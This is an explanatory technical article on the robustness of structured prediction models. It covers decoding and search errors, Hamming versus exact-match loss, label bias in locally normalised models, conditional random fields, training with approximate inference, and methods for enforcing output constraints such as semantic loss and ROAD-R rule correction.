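# Robustness of structured prediction models: why predicting structured outputs induces new failure modes

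## What structured prediction is and how its errors differ from a classifier's

Structured prediction is machine learning in which the output has several interdependent parts. A model that tags every word of a sentence with its part of speech does structured prediction, and so does one that translates a paragraph or writes a computer program. An ordinary classifier returns a single label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", or one of the ten digits. Large language models do structured prediction, since they write even a short answer as a sequence of choices, each depending on the earlier ones.

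When a classifier errs, it outputs the wrong label. A structured output has several parts, and it can be useless even when nearly all of them are right, or contain parts that each look reasonable but cannot occur together. A structured prediction model is robust if its outputs stay correct, or at least valid and close to correct, when an early part is wrong or when the input or the right answer is unlike anything in the training data.

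### Outputs too numerous to list

Choi (2018), in *Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction*, sorts prediction problems by the number of possible answers. Binary classification has 2, and multi-class classification has a modest number M. If an output has m parts and each part can take M values, there are M^m possible answers. For example, a 20-word sentence and a set of 12 tags give 12^20, or about 4 × 10^21, possible taggings. If the parts were independent of each other, one could train twenty small classifiers instead. Structured prediction assumes that the parts depend on each other and that a model gains by predicting them together.

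*Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) formally defines a structured prediction problem as a classification problem in which each label y is a vector of parts (y₁, …, y_T), T can vary between inputs, and each wrong answer has its own cost. The goal is to find a function from inputs to outputs with the lowest expected cost. Under this definition, the only two differences from ordinary classification, both very important, are the size and internal structure of the label set.

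Tagging is the simplest of three recurring examples. A tagger should label the words in "Book flights early" as verb, noun and adverb, which is difficult because "book" is more often a noun.

The road scene comes from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of driving videos. Each box around an object carries a subset of 41 labels, which cover the kind of road user (pedestrian, bus), what it is doing (braking, crossing) and where it is (pavement, junction). There are 2^41 subsets, about 2.2 trillion, but most make no sense. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. *ROAD-R* includes 243 such rules, which leave 4,985,868 admissible subsets, or about one in 440,000.

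The third example is a short record in JSON, a text format of named fields and nested lists that programs use to exchange data. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the input contains two encyclopaedia paragraphs, which show that the film director Hal Ashby was American and that Ciro Ippolito is Italian. The question is whether the two share a nationality. The model must return a list of directors, each with a name and a nationality, then a true-or-false field for whether the nationalities match, then a line of reasoning. A schema, a formal description of the required fields and their types, fixes the shape of the record but not its content. A record with "American", "Italian" and "true" therefore satisfies the schema even though it contradicts itself.

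### Scores, factorisation and decoding

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, set out the standard formulation. For an input x there is a set Y(x) of well-formed outputs. For the tagger, Y(x) holds every sequence with one tag per word; for a text generator, every string up to some maximum length that ends with an end marker. A trained model supplies a score s(x, y) for each candidate, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score:

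y* = argmax over y in Y(x) of s(x, y)

Decoding is the procedure that picks an output from the scores. A ten-way classifier only has to compare ten numbers, but exact search over structured outputs can take time exponential in the output's length. If a tagger's score links each tag only to its neighbour, the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, can find the best of 4 × 10^21 possible tag sequences in a few thousand steps. Modern neural networks let every part of the output depend on all the earlier parts, so this method no longer works.

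Most of these networks are autoregressive: they produce the output piece by piece, each piece conditioned on those before it. For language models the piece is a token, a word or part of a word, and the portion already produced is the prefix. The justification, which Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, lays out, is the chain rule of probability:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

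or, more briefly, the product over t of p(y_t | x, earlier parts). The identity holds for any joint distribution whatever, so factorising costs nothing in itself. Errors come in through the learned conditional probabilities and through decoding. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and that sum, log p(y | x), is the usual score s(x, y).

Teacher forcing, the usual way to train such a model, raises the probability of each correct piece given the correct pieces before it. In training on "Book flights early", the tagger learns to predict the tag of "flights" after the correct tag "verb", regardless of what it would have predicted for "Book". In use, no correct tags are available, so the model relies on its own earlier predictions. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) therefore separates next-token prediction in training, where the prefix comes from the data, from next-token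 prediction in use, where it comes from the model. People tend to discuss both under one name.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable piece at every step. This takes little computation, but it can miss the most probable output, because that output may begin with a less probable piece, as *Neural Text Generation* (2017) points out. Suppose the tagger gives "Book" a probability of 0.6 of being a noun and 0.4 of being a verb. After "noun", the most probable tag for "flights" has a probability of 0.55. After "verb", the tag "noun" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "noun" for "Book" and ends with a pair of tags whose probability is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, while verb followed by noun has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

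At each step, beam search extends every partial output it holds and keeps only the k best. A beam of two would have kept both readings of "Book" and found the better pair. Beam search with k = 1 is greedy decoding, and with unlimited k it is exact search. By the formulas in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), greedy decoding of the 20-word sentence takes about 12 × 20 = 240 evaluations, and a beam of five takes about 1,200.

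A wider beam does not guarantee a more probable result. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) gives a three-step example where greedy decoding finds an output of probability 0.18 and a beam of two finds a less probable one. This can happen when two prefixes that are more probable early on displace the one that leads to a more probable output. Another method, sampling, draws each piece at random according to its probability and does not try to find the most probable output.

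### Two ways to count mistakes

Hamming loss is the share of parts that are wrong. An output passes exact match only if every part is right. If a model gets one of the 41 labels on a road-scene box wrong, its Hamming loss is 1/41, about 2.4%, and it fails exact match. Singh and colleagues apply the same two ideas to JSON. Their Value Accuracy is the share of fields with exactly the right value, and their Perfect Response requires the entire record to be right. A field counts as wrong if the model gives "United States" where the answer is "American", or if it lists the right values in the wrong order.

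Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, complain that both measures are extreme, and they have a point. A model that assigns no labels at all to a box with three true ones has a Hamming loss of only 3/41, or 7%. Exact match, for its part, treats one wrong label and forty wrong labels alike. The two are at least tied together. For an output of c parts, as Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, show,

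Hamming loss ≤ exact-match loss ≤ c × Hamming loss

where exact-match loss is 1 for any output with a mistake in it and 0 otherwise.

What I find people miss most easily is absent from that inequality.

The best prediction for exact match can differ from the best for Hamming loss, even with the same probabilities. Suppose a box holds exactly one road user, and the model gives pedestrian 0.4, cyclist 0.35 and motorbike 0.25. For exact match, the best answer is "pedestrian", which is right 40% of the time. Hamming loss scores each label separately, and each is more likely absent than present, so the best answer is no label at all. That answer always gets one of the three labels wrong, whereas "pedestrian" gets 1.2 wrong on average. But predicting no label breaks the ROAD-R rule that every box must have at least one road user or traffic light.

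Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that, in general, the best prediction under Hamming loss takes the most probable value of each part, while the best prediction under exact match is the most probable whole. *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (2014) notes that in practice people usually search for the most probable whole even when they care about Hamming error, partly because this avoids a computationally demanding normalisation.

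### From wrong parts to a wrong whole

If an output has 20 parts and each is right 98% of the time, Hamming loss is 2% regardless of how the errors overlap, but the probability that the whole output is right depends on the overlap. If the errors are independent, that probability is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If all the errors fall in the same 2% of outputs, it is 98%. If no two errors fall in the same output, each part is wrong in a different 2% of outputs, and the probability is 60%.

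The general statement needs no assumption about independence. Write ε_i for the error rate of part i. Then

max ε_i ≤ chance of at least one error ≤ min(1, ε₁ + … + ε_T)

A structured output's error rate is at least that of its worst part, because an error in any part makes the whole output wrong. It is at most the sum of the parts' error rates, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for answers assembled from the answers to subproblems. In its example, an answer has ten parts, each with 90% accuracy, and the whole can be right anywhere from 90% of the time to never.

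So the 67% is one point in a wide range, and real errors often cluster. For instance, *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models writing JSON can put an entire record in the wrong place with all its fields intact.

There is a second route to the same 67%, without independence. If 98% is the chance of getting the next part right given that all the earlier parts are right, the chain rule gives 0.98^20 directly. On this reading, whatever the model does after its first mistake has no effect on exact match, which is lost already. It affects only how many further parts go wrong. (Whether accuracy over long outputs really decays at such a constant rate is disputed.)

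### What a single-label classifier never faces

Four properties separate structured prediction from single-label classification, and each opens its own way to fail.

An autoregressive model's predictions become its inputs. Once the tagger has labeled "Book" a noun, it must tag "flights" after a wrong prefix, which teacher forcing never gave it for this sentence. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the danger that the model, in use, conditions on prefixes that were absent from its training. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because its label for one message does not affect its label for the next. Some structured models also avoid it, such as one that scores all 41 road-scene labels at once and so does not condition on a prefix.

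The parts of a structured output must also be valid together. Any label a classifier picks from its list is a legal answer, even when it is wrong. But a road-scene model that accepts every label above some threshold can accept both "red" and "green" for the same traffic light, and a JSON generator can omit a bracket or a required field. An output that breaks a rule every valid output must satisfy is called a constraint violation, and it can often be detected without knowing the right answer.

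Structured prediction can also fail during the search for an output. If a ten-way classifier returns the wrong digit, its scores were wrong, but a structured model can give the correct output the highest score and still return something else because greedy or beam decoding never reached it. The decoder can also find the highest-scoring output when that output is bad. Changing the decoder can therefore make the answers better or worse even if the model is unchanged.

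Finally, the right answer may be a combination that the training data did not contain. A digit classifier normally trains on examples of all ten digits, but no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of 4 × 10^21 tag sequences. New combinations are therefore routine, and most cause no problems because their local patterns are familiar. Problems arise when the arrangement itself is unfamiliar, as in a JSON record nested more deeply than any in training. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation.

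Classifiers and structured models also share two other threats. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make the model err. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Both can take more forms when outputs are structured. An attacker can target one field of a predicted record and leave the rest intact, and the correct outputs can differ in structure from those in the training data even when every word of the input appeared there.

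## Scoring one step at a time and scoring whole outputs (2001 to 2016)

A structured model can turn its scores into probabilities in two ways. Local normalisation makes the probabilities of all options for the next part sum to one at each step, while global normalisation makes the probabilities of all complete outputs sum to one. The choice affects whether late evidence can overturn an early decision.

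### Label bias

In *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira described a weakness of locally normalised taggers that they called label bias. Léon Bottou had discussed it ten years earlier in a thesis on speech recognition. Label bias affects maximum entropy Markov models (MEMMs), which move through states, usually one per label. At each step, an MEMM uses the current state and the input to assign a probability to every possible next state.

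Because these probabilities sum to one, every state passes on exactly as much probability as it received. The input can change only how that amount is split among the successors, so a state with a single successor passes everything to it, whatever the input.

Lafferty and colleagues illustrate this with a small automaton that reads three letters and classifies the word as "rib" or "rob". From the start state, the letter r leads into either of two branches. The upper branch is meant for i and then b, and the lower for o and then b. Neither branch forks again.

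Suppose that 52% of the training words are "rob" and that the input is r, i, b. The first letter fits both branches, so the model gives the upper branch ("rib") a probability of 0.48 and the lower branch ("rob") 0.52. In training, the next letter, i, was common on the upper branch and almost never appeared on the lower one. But each state on these branches has only one outgoing transition, which gets probability 1 whatever the letter is. "Rib" therefore scores 0.48 × 1 × 1 and "rob" scores 0.52 × 1 × 1, so the model outputs "rob", as it would for any input that starts with r. Exact search doesn't help, because "rob" has the higher score.

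To test this, Lafferty and colleagues generated data from a noisy version of the automaton, in which each state emits its own letter with probability 29/32 and each of the three other letters with probability 1/32. They trained on 2,000 samples and tested on 500. The MEMM's error rate was 42%, not far from that of guessing between the two words. A globally normalised model with the same states had an error rate of 4.6%.

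One can sometimes repair the automaton by hand. Bottou had suggested merging the two states that follow r, so that the paths split at the letter where the words differ. But this isn't always possible, and it can make the number of states explode.

### Conditional random fields

The globally normalised model in that experiment was a conditional random field (CRF). For a chain of labels, its formula is

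p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Z(x), where s(x, y) = Σ_i ψ_i(y_i−1, y_i, x)

and Z(x) = Σ exp(s(x, y′)), summed over all outputs y′ in Y(x)

Each ψ_i is a weighted sum of features, such as "this word has a capital letter and its tag is proper noun". The scores that leave a state don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a state with one successor can still penalise a path when the input doesn't fit. In the rib/rob example, reading i could multiply the upper path by 29/32 and the lower path by 1/32, to match the noise in the data. Dividing by the total then gives "rib" a probability of about 96%, even with the initial preference for "rob" included.

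A CRF has to compute Z(x), a sum over every possible output. On a chain, dynamic programming reduces this sum to a product of small matrices, one per position. Training is still slow because it repeats the computation for every sentence in every round. When Lafferty and colleagues tagged the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text, an MEMM converged in about 100 rounds. A CRF that started from the MEMM's weights took 1,000, and one that started from scratch had not converged after 2,000. *Diffusion-MF* (2026) still describes chain CRFs as difficult to parallelise and points to approximations that handle each position independently.

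On real text, the CRF's gain over the MEMM was also much smaller than on the automaton. The CRF mistagged 5.55% of words and the MEMM 6.37%. Adding simple spelling features, such as capitals, hyphens and common suffixes, cut these error rates to 4.27% and 4.81%. The spelling features helped the MEMM more than switching to global normalisation would have.

Structured support vector machines avoid Z(x) by giving up probabilities. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, require the correct output y_i to outscore every other output y by a margin that grows with the loss:

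s(x_i, y_i) − s(x_i, y) ≥ Δ(y_i, y) − ξ_i

Here Δ is the loss, such as Hamming loss, for which Taskar and colleagues had already proposed such a margin. The slack ξ_i is the amount by which the model falls short of the margin, and training keeps both the slacks and the weights small. In a 20-word sentence, a tagging with one mistake must score at least 0.05 below the correct one, and a tagging with every word wrong must score at least 1 below it. The slack is always at least as large as the loss of the model's own prediction, so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on training error. There are far too many constraints to list, so training repeatedly finds the output that violates its constraint most, adds that constraint to a working set and solves the smaller problem. However, an output with a very high loss can dominate training even when its score is far below the correct one's. Tsochantaridis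 and colleagues offer a variant that multiplies the violation by the loss, which concentrates training on close competitors.

### What lookahead repairs

Label bias can limit which distributions a model can represent, even when the model is a powerful neural network rather than a small automaton. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers models that score decision i using the earlier decisions and only the first i input symbols. Under that restriction, globally normalised models can represent every distribution that locally normalised models can, and some that locally normalised models cannot. The theorem extends one that Smith and Johnson proved in 2007.

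A global model can represent any distribution that a local model can, because if its scores are the logarithms of the local model's probabilities, then Z(x) is 1 and the two models are identical. To show that the reverse is false, Andor and colleagues use a language with two sentences. The correct tags for "a b c" are A B C, and the correct tags for "a b e" are A D E. A local model must divide its probability between B and D before it reads the third symbol, so the split is the same for both sentences. The probabilities of the two correct answers therefore sum to at most 1, for instance 50% each.

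A global model can give both answers a probability close to 1. Suppose it adds α to a tagging's score for each pair of neighbouring tags and each symbol-tag pair that occurs in the data. On "a b c", the tagging A B C scores 5α and every other tagging scores at most 4α. As α grows, the correct answer takes nearly all the probability. The score for tagging b still doesn't depend on c, but a poor fit between the third symbol and its tag now lowers the probability of the whole tagging.

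Letting the local model read one symbol ahead solves this example. Repeating the b in the middle of each sentence makes the model fail again, and with enough repetitions, any fixed amount of lookahead fails. Only a local model that reads the entire input can represent every distribution.

Andor and colleagues tested this on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, using a parser that builds the links through a sequence of small actions. On Wall Street Journal text, it attached 94.61% of words correctly with global normalisation and beam search, 93.59% with local normalisation and beam search, and 92.95% with local normalisation and greedy decoding. When they hid all the words to the right of the current position, the figures were 93.60%, 81.35% and 76.96%. The gap between the two beam-search parsers grew from about one point to twelve, which is strong evidence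 for the theorem's mechanism. They think label bias may also explain much of the one-point gap. Differences in training are another possible explanation, because the global objective compares the correct parse with alternatives that the model produces, while the local objective uses only correct prefixes.

In sentence compression, where a model shortens a sentence by deleting words, a local model can prefer deleting every word to a better compression. For a sentence about the former Pakistani leader Pervez Musharraf, the local model gave the empty compression a probability of 0.16 and greedy decoding's output 0.13. The global model gave the empty compression less than 0.0001. The error came from the local model's probabilities, not from the search. Translation researchers later found the same problem with beam search.

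Computing the true Z(x) for the global parser was intractable, so Andor and colleagues summed over only the candidates in the beam, plus the correct one. If the correct prefix fell out of the beam during training, they updated the weights at that point.

Modern language models are locally normalised, but the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, since each token is conditioned on the entire prompt. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes an exact one-to-one correspondence between autoregressive models and models that score whole outputs, provided the scoring functions are unrestricted. The two kinds of model still differ in what the network has to learn. An autoregressive network must include in each step's score the sum over everything that could still follow, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*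 (2026) explains, and a real network may do this badly. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows that a related distortion appears when a decoder masks forbidden tokens one step at a time. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the most probable sentence is NP-hard even with local normalisation, so no efficient exact method is known.

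### Learning with an approximate search

Training a CRF or a structured support vector machine involves repeated inference, which means computing the best output or the sum Z(x) under the current weights. Exact inference is fast on a chain. If all 41 labels on a road-scene box can influence each other, exact inference is NP-hard in general, so people use approximations. An approximation with a good guarantee can still be unsafe to train with.

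Kulesza and Pereira, in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (2007), gave two counterexamples. The first is a triangle of nodes. Node 1 can take label A or B, node 2 B or C, and node 3 C or A. Each edge gives a reward if its two nodes have the same label, which can happen on at most one edge at a time. The best score is therefore the largest of the three rewards.

The approximation is a linear programming relaxation, which permits fractional labels. It can give every node half of each label, so that every edge half matches and the score is half the sum of the rewards. With rewards of 4, 3 and 3, this fractional answer scores 5, while the best labelling without fractions scores 4. The relaxation's score is never more than 1.5 times the true optimum, but the fractional answer gives no information about which labels to choose.

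Suppose a model must learn to match the edge with the largest input value, from the inputs (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4). Equal weights solve the task with exact inference, but no weights solve it with the relaxation. The correct edge outscores the other two on all three inputs only if each weight exceeds three quarters of every other weight. If w is the first edge's weight, the fractional answer on the input (4, 3, 3) therefore scores more than ½(4w + 2.25w + 2.25w) = 4.25w, while the correct labelling scores only 4w.

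In the second counterexample, good weights exist, but training moves away from them. The approximation is loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange messages about their likely labels. It is exact on trees but can be wrong on graphs with loops. In a four-node graph, it overweights two of the nodes by about 9%, which is enough to change the correct weights from (−1, 1) under exact inference to (1, −1). Kulesza and Pereira combined belief propagation with the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the weights after each mistake as though inference were exact. Each pass through the data moves the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), so they keep moving further from the solution.

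Some approximations do not break learning in this way. Kulesza and Pereira also prove that the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes with the relaxation, as long as some weights separate the data under the relaxation itself.

Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, explain why relaxations are safer approximations for training than greedy search or belief propagation. Greedy search and belief propagation are undergenerating because they consider only some of the valid outputs, so training can miss a violated constraint and stop too early. Relaxations are overgenerating because they consider all valid outputs and some fractional ones. Any solution that satisfies this larger set of constraints also satisfies the real ones, although the extra constraints may make it suboptimal.

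Finley and Joachims used six multi-label datasets to train models that score every pair of labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels on two of the datasets, Yeast (gene functions) and Mediamill (video). A fractional label counts as half wrong.

| Inference in training | Yeast, exact prediction | Yeast, relaxed prediction | Mediamill, exact prediction | Mediamill, relaxed prediction |
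|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20.2 | 45.9 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Relaxation | 20.5 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Belief propagation | 24.3 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

The 45.9% and 36.8% figures come from models trained with exact inference and then used with an approximation. On Yeast, the relaxation left 84% of labels fractional for the model trained with exact inference. Training with the relaxation reduced this to 0.4%, because it penalized fractional answers and the weights adapted to avoid them. Meshi and colleagues later gave a theoretical account of this effect in *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction* (2015).

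On five of the six datasets, modelling the dependencies between labels and training with belief propagation gave worse results than ignoring the dependencies. A model with no links between labels had an error rate of 20.9% on Yeast and 18.6% on Mediamill.

The size of the approximation error seems to matter less than its kind. Finley and Joachims also built an artificial search that returned outputs with about 90% of the best achievable score. On most datasets the loss barely changed, though on one synthetic set it rose from 6.9% to 13.2%. *More data means less inference* (Sontag, Meshi and colleagues, 2010) avoids the issue by replacing full inference in training with a method similar to pseudo-likelihood, which fits each part of the output given the correct values of the others. The paper shows that this method reaches the right answer if the training examples are varied enough.

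### Output shapes that absorb noise

Dependencies between parts can also correct errors, and *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* analyses when they do. Each of N nodes, such as the pixels of an image, has a true label of +1 or −1. The predictor receives a report on whether each pair of neighbours has the same label, which is wrong with probability p, and a report on each node's own label, which is wrong with probability q. It can use all the reports together. The interesting case has a small p and a q near one half, so the reports on pairs are reliable but those on single nodes are little better than chance.

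Suppose first that the nodes form a path. Only one route then connects two distant nodes, and each wrong comparison along it reverses the inferred relation between them. With p = 1%, combining the comparisons between nodes 100 steps apart gives the right relation only about 57% of the time. If the node reports are nearly useless, every algorithm mislabels a constant fraction of a long enough path on average, however small p is.

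In a grid, most nodes have four neighbours. An algorithm that picks the labelling consistent with the most comparisons can get a single interior node wrong only if at least two of the node's four comparisons are wrong, which happens with probability about 6p². It can get a larger region wrong only if at least half the comparisons along the region's boundary are wrong, which rapidly becomes less likely as the boundary gets longer. Summing over all regions gives an expected error proportional to p²N, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

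Reversing every label leaves the comparisons between nodes unchanged, so a majority vote of the node reports decides between the two labellings. The guarantee holds for p below 1/39 and q slightly below one half, and the procedure runs in polynomial time on a grid. For p up to 0.017, the main term in the bound on the first step's error is at most 8p²N, or 8 wrong pixels in 10,000 when p = 1%. In simulations on a 20 × 20 grid with q = 0.4, the procedure nearly matched the best possible predictor at low p but fell further behind as p rose. The bounds also hold if an adversary chooses what the corrupted reports contain, but not which reports are corrupted.

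The result for paths depends heavily on the node reports being almost uninformative. Foster, Reichman and Sridharan (2017), in *Inference in Sparse Graphs with Pairwise Measurements and Side Information*, proved that if q is bounded away from one half, an efficient algorithm achieves an error of roughly pN on any tree, including a path. From the labellings that contradict few of the comparisons, the algorithm picks the one that best fits the node reports. The grid still has a lower error, since p² is much smaller than p. The bound for trees also grows as 1/(½ − q)², so it is not very informative when the node reports are weak. A part-of-speech tagger's output is also a path, but most words are strong evidence for their own tags, so a misleading link between two tags need not cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

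## Outputs whose parts contradict each other or break rules (from 2004)

A conditional random field scores the links between parts of the output, which makes training slow and inference difficult. Many neural networks avoid these problems by predicting each part separately from the input. The combined output can then be impossible even if each prediction is reasonable on its own.

### Likely parts, impossible wholes

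Suppose the only valid outputs are AB and CD, which are equally likely. A model that treats the two positions as independent can learn, at best, that the first letter is equally likely to be A or C and the second B or D. Sampling from these probabilities gives AB, AD, CB and CD a quarter of the time each, so half of the outputs are invalid. More data would not help, because each learned probability is already correct. If the two valid outputs were ten letters long and differed at every position, only 2 × (1/2)^10 of the samples, or about 0.2%, would be valid.

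Choosing the most probable letter at each position can also produce an invalid output. Suppose the valid outputs are AB with probability 0.4, CD with 0.3 and ED with 0.3. The most probable first letter is A (0.4) and the most probable second letter is D (0.6), so this method outputs AD, which is not valid.

### Imposing rules at decoding

One remedy is to leave the separate predictors unchanged and search for the best combination of their outputs that obeys the rules. Roth and Yih did this for news sentences in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2004). The task was to label names as people, places or organisations, and to find relations between them, such as "lives in" or "kill". The rules restrict which entities a relation can join, so "lives in" must join a person and a place.

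Roth and Yih trained separate classifiers for entities and relations, neither using the other's predictions. They then searched for the joint labelling with the lowest total penalty. A label with probability p adds a penalty of −log p, and a forbidden combination adds an infinite penalty.

Suppose the relation classifier gives "lives in" a probability of 0.8 and "no relation" 0.2, while the entity classifier gives the second name 0.6 for "person" and 0.4 for "place". The most probable labels, "lives in" and "person", contradict each other because a person can only live in a place. Keeping the relation and changing the entity has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, while keeping the entity and dropping the relation has 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The most probable consistent labelling therefore keeps "lives in" and changes "person" to "place", because the relation classifier was more confident than the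 entity classifier.

Roth and Yih used integer linear programming to find this labelling in a sentence with many names. Each possible label becomes a 0-or-1 variable, the rules become linear equations, and a solver minimises the objective function. The problem is intractable in general, but in thousands of cases the relaxation that permits fractional labels returned whole numbers every time, so the answers were exact.

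On 1,437 sentences, between 5% and 25% of the separate classifiers' predictions were incoherent, meaning that they had the right relation but the wrong type for one of its names. Joint decoding produced no incoherent predictions and also improved accuracy. For "located in", the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 48.2% to 56.2%. The whole gain came from precision, which rose from 43.0% to 59.5% while recall fell slightly, so the rules mostly removed wrongly predicted relations.

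The solver also accepts new rules without retraining. For sentences known to describe a killing, Roth and Yih added that fact as an equation and reached an F1 score of 86.2% for "kill", compared with 81.7% on all sentences, though the restricted task is also easier.

### Penalising violations in training

A second remedy teaches the rule to the network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from a network that gives each yes-or-no label i a separate probability p_i. They add a penalty to the usual training loss: the negative log probability that labels drawn independently from these p_i satisfy the rule. Up to a constant factor,

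semantic loss = −log Σ_y Π_{i: y_i = 1} p_i × Π_{i: y_i = 0} (1 − p_i)

where the sum runs over every output y that satisfies the rule.

Take the rule "exactly one of three labels" and the probabilities from the earlier road-user example: 0.4 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.25 for motorbike. The three valid outputs have these probabilities:

- pedestrian only: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.195
- cyclist only: 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.1575
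- motorbike only: 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0975

The probabilities of the outputs that satisfy the rule sum to 0.45, so independent draws break it more than half the time, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. If the three labels instead have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.20, whichever label has the 0.9.

The formula doesn't use the right answer, so it also works on unlabelled examples. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and the rest unlabelled, the penalty raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the digits were labelled, the penalty made almost no difference, because the network had already learned to pick one digit.

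The effect is larger for harder rules. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path between two points of a 4 × 4 grid with some edges missing. Without the penalty, it got 85.9% of the individual edges right, but only 7.0% of its outputs were paths between the two points. The penalty raised the share of valid paths to 69.9% and the share of entirely correct outputs from 5.6% to 28.5%, while accuracy on individual edges fell to 83.1%. For a similar network that ranked four types of sushi for a person, the penalty raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%.

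In the AB/CD example, an independent model must either always produce AB or always produce CD to avoid ever producing an invalid output. The penalty therefore pushes the model to give up one of two equally good answers.

Computing the penalty can also take a lot of computation, because a huge number of outputs may satisfy a rule. Xu and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, then use it to compute the penalty in time proportional to the circuit's size. But for some rules, exact compilation is itself a hard problem.

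### Building the rule into the distribution

Even with the penalty, 30% of the grid outputs were not valid paths. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, remove the remaining violations by replacing the network's last layer with

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is a learned distribution over outputs, c is 1 if the output satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the sum of q × c over all outputs. In the road-user example, if the labels are independent under q, Z is the 0.45 computed above. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.43 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.22 for motorbike, and every other combination gets zero.

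The layer need not treat labels as independent. If q is a mixture of several models that each do, one can give AB a high probability and another CD, so both answers remain likely. Ahmed and colleagues represent q and c as circuits with matching structure, which lets them compute Z exactly in time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

They compared the methods on the grid and sushi tasks and on a larger task, which was to find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 terrain map from the computer game Warcraft II. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely right and the percentage that were valid. In this rerun, semantic loss produced somewhat more valid outputs than Xu and colleagues had reported.

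| Model | Grid, right | Grid, valid | Sushi, right | Sushi, valid | Warcraft, right | Warcraft, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 5.6 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Semantic loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 15.0 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 | 100 |

On the Warcraft maps, the independent model still labelled more individual squares correctly, 97.7% against 96.3%. Hamming loss counts only wrongly labelled squares, so someone who looked only at it would have chosen the independent model, even though 43% of its routes were broken.

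The gain comes from more than validity. On twelve datasets with hierarchical labels, Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with a network whose outputs also satisfy every rule but which handles dependencies between labels less flexibly. The layer produced significantly more entirely correct outputs on eleven of the twelve. On a dataset of microscopic algae, for example, 58.7% of its outputs were entirely correct, compared with 48.2% for the other network.

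*Predict and Constrain* (Brukhim and Globerson, 2018) uses a related method to handle a rule that varies with the input, namely how many labels are present. One network predicts this number, and the decoder then repeatedly improves the labels' scores and projects them back towards that total. The method relies on the observation that it is easier to learn how many labels apply than which ones.

### Road scenes and rules that hold

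With the 243 rules of ROAD-R, researchers could test penalties and corrections on realistic detectors. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors. At every score threshold they tried for accepting a label, from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. All six detectors sometimes reported a traffic light that was red and green at once. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee fewer violations, since one of the more accurate detectors broke more rules than a less accurate one.

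These figures probably overstate how often the detectors contradicted themselves. Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, but two others require each box to contain a road user or traffic light and everything except a traffic light to have a location. A box with no accepted labels breaks exactly these two rules, and most predictions broke about two. Many violations may therefore be missing labels, especially at high thresholds.

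Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth that a network can learn from. The penalties often improved accuracy a little, but none significantly reduced the number of rule-breaking predictions. A solver that corrected the outputs afterwards removed every violation, taking at most about a millisecond per prediction.

When the solver changed as few labels as possible, the accuracy of all six detectors fell. If a detector gives "red" a score of 0.9 and "green" 0.55, deleting either one is a single change, so this criterion ranks the two deletions equally. When the solver instead weighted each change by how reliable the detector was on that label, accuracy never fell. Combining this weighted correction with a penalty gave the best result, a mean average precision of 31.8% for a detector that had scored 30.8% without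 either.

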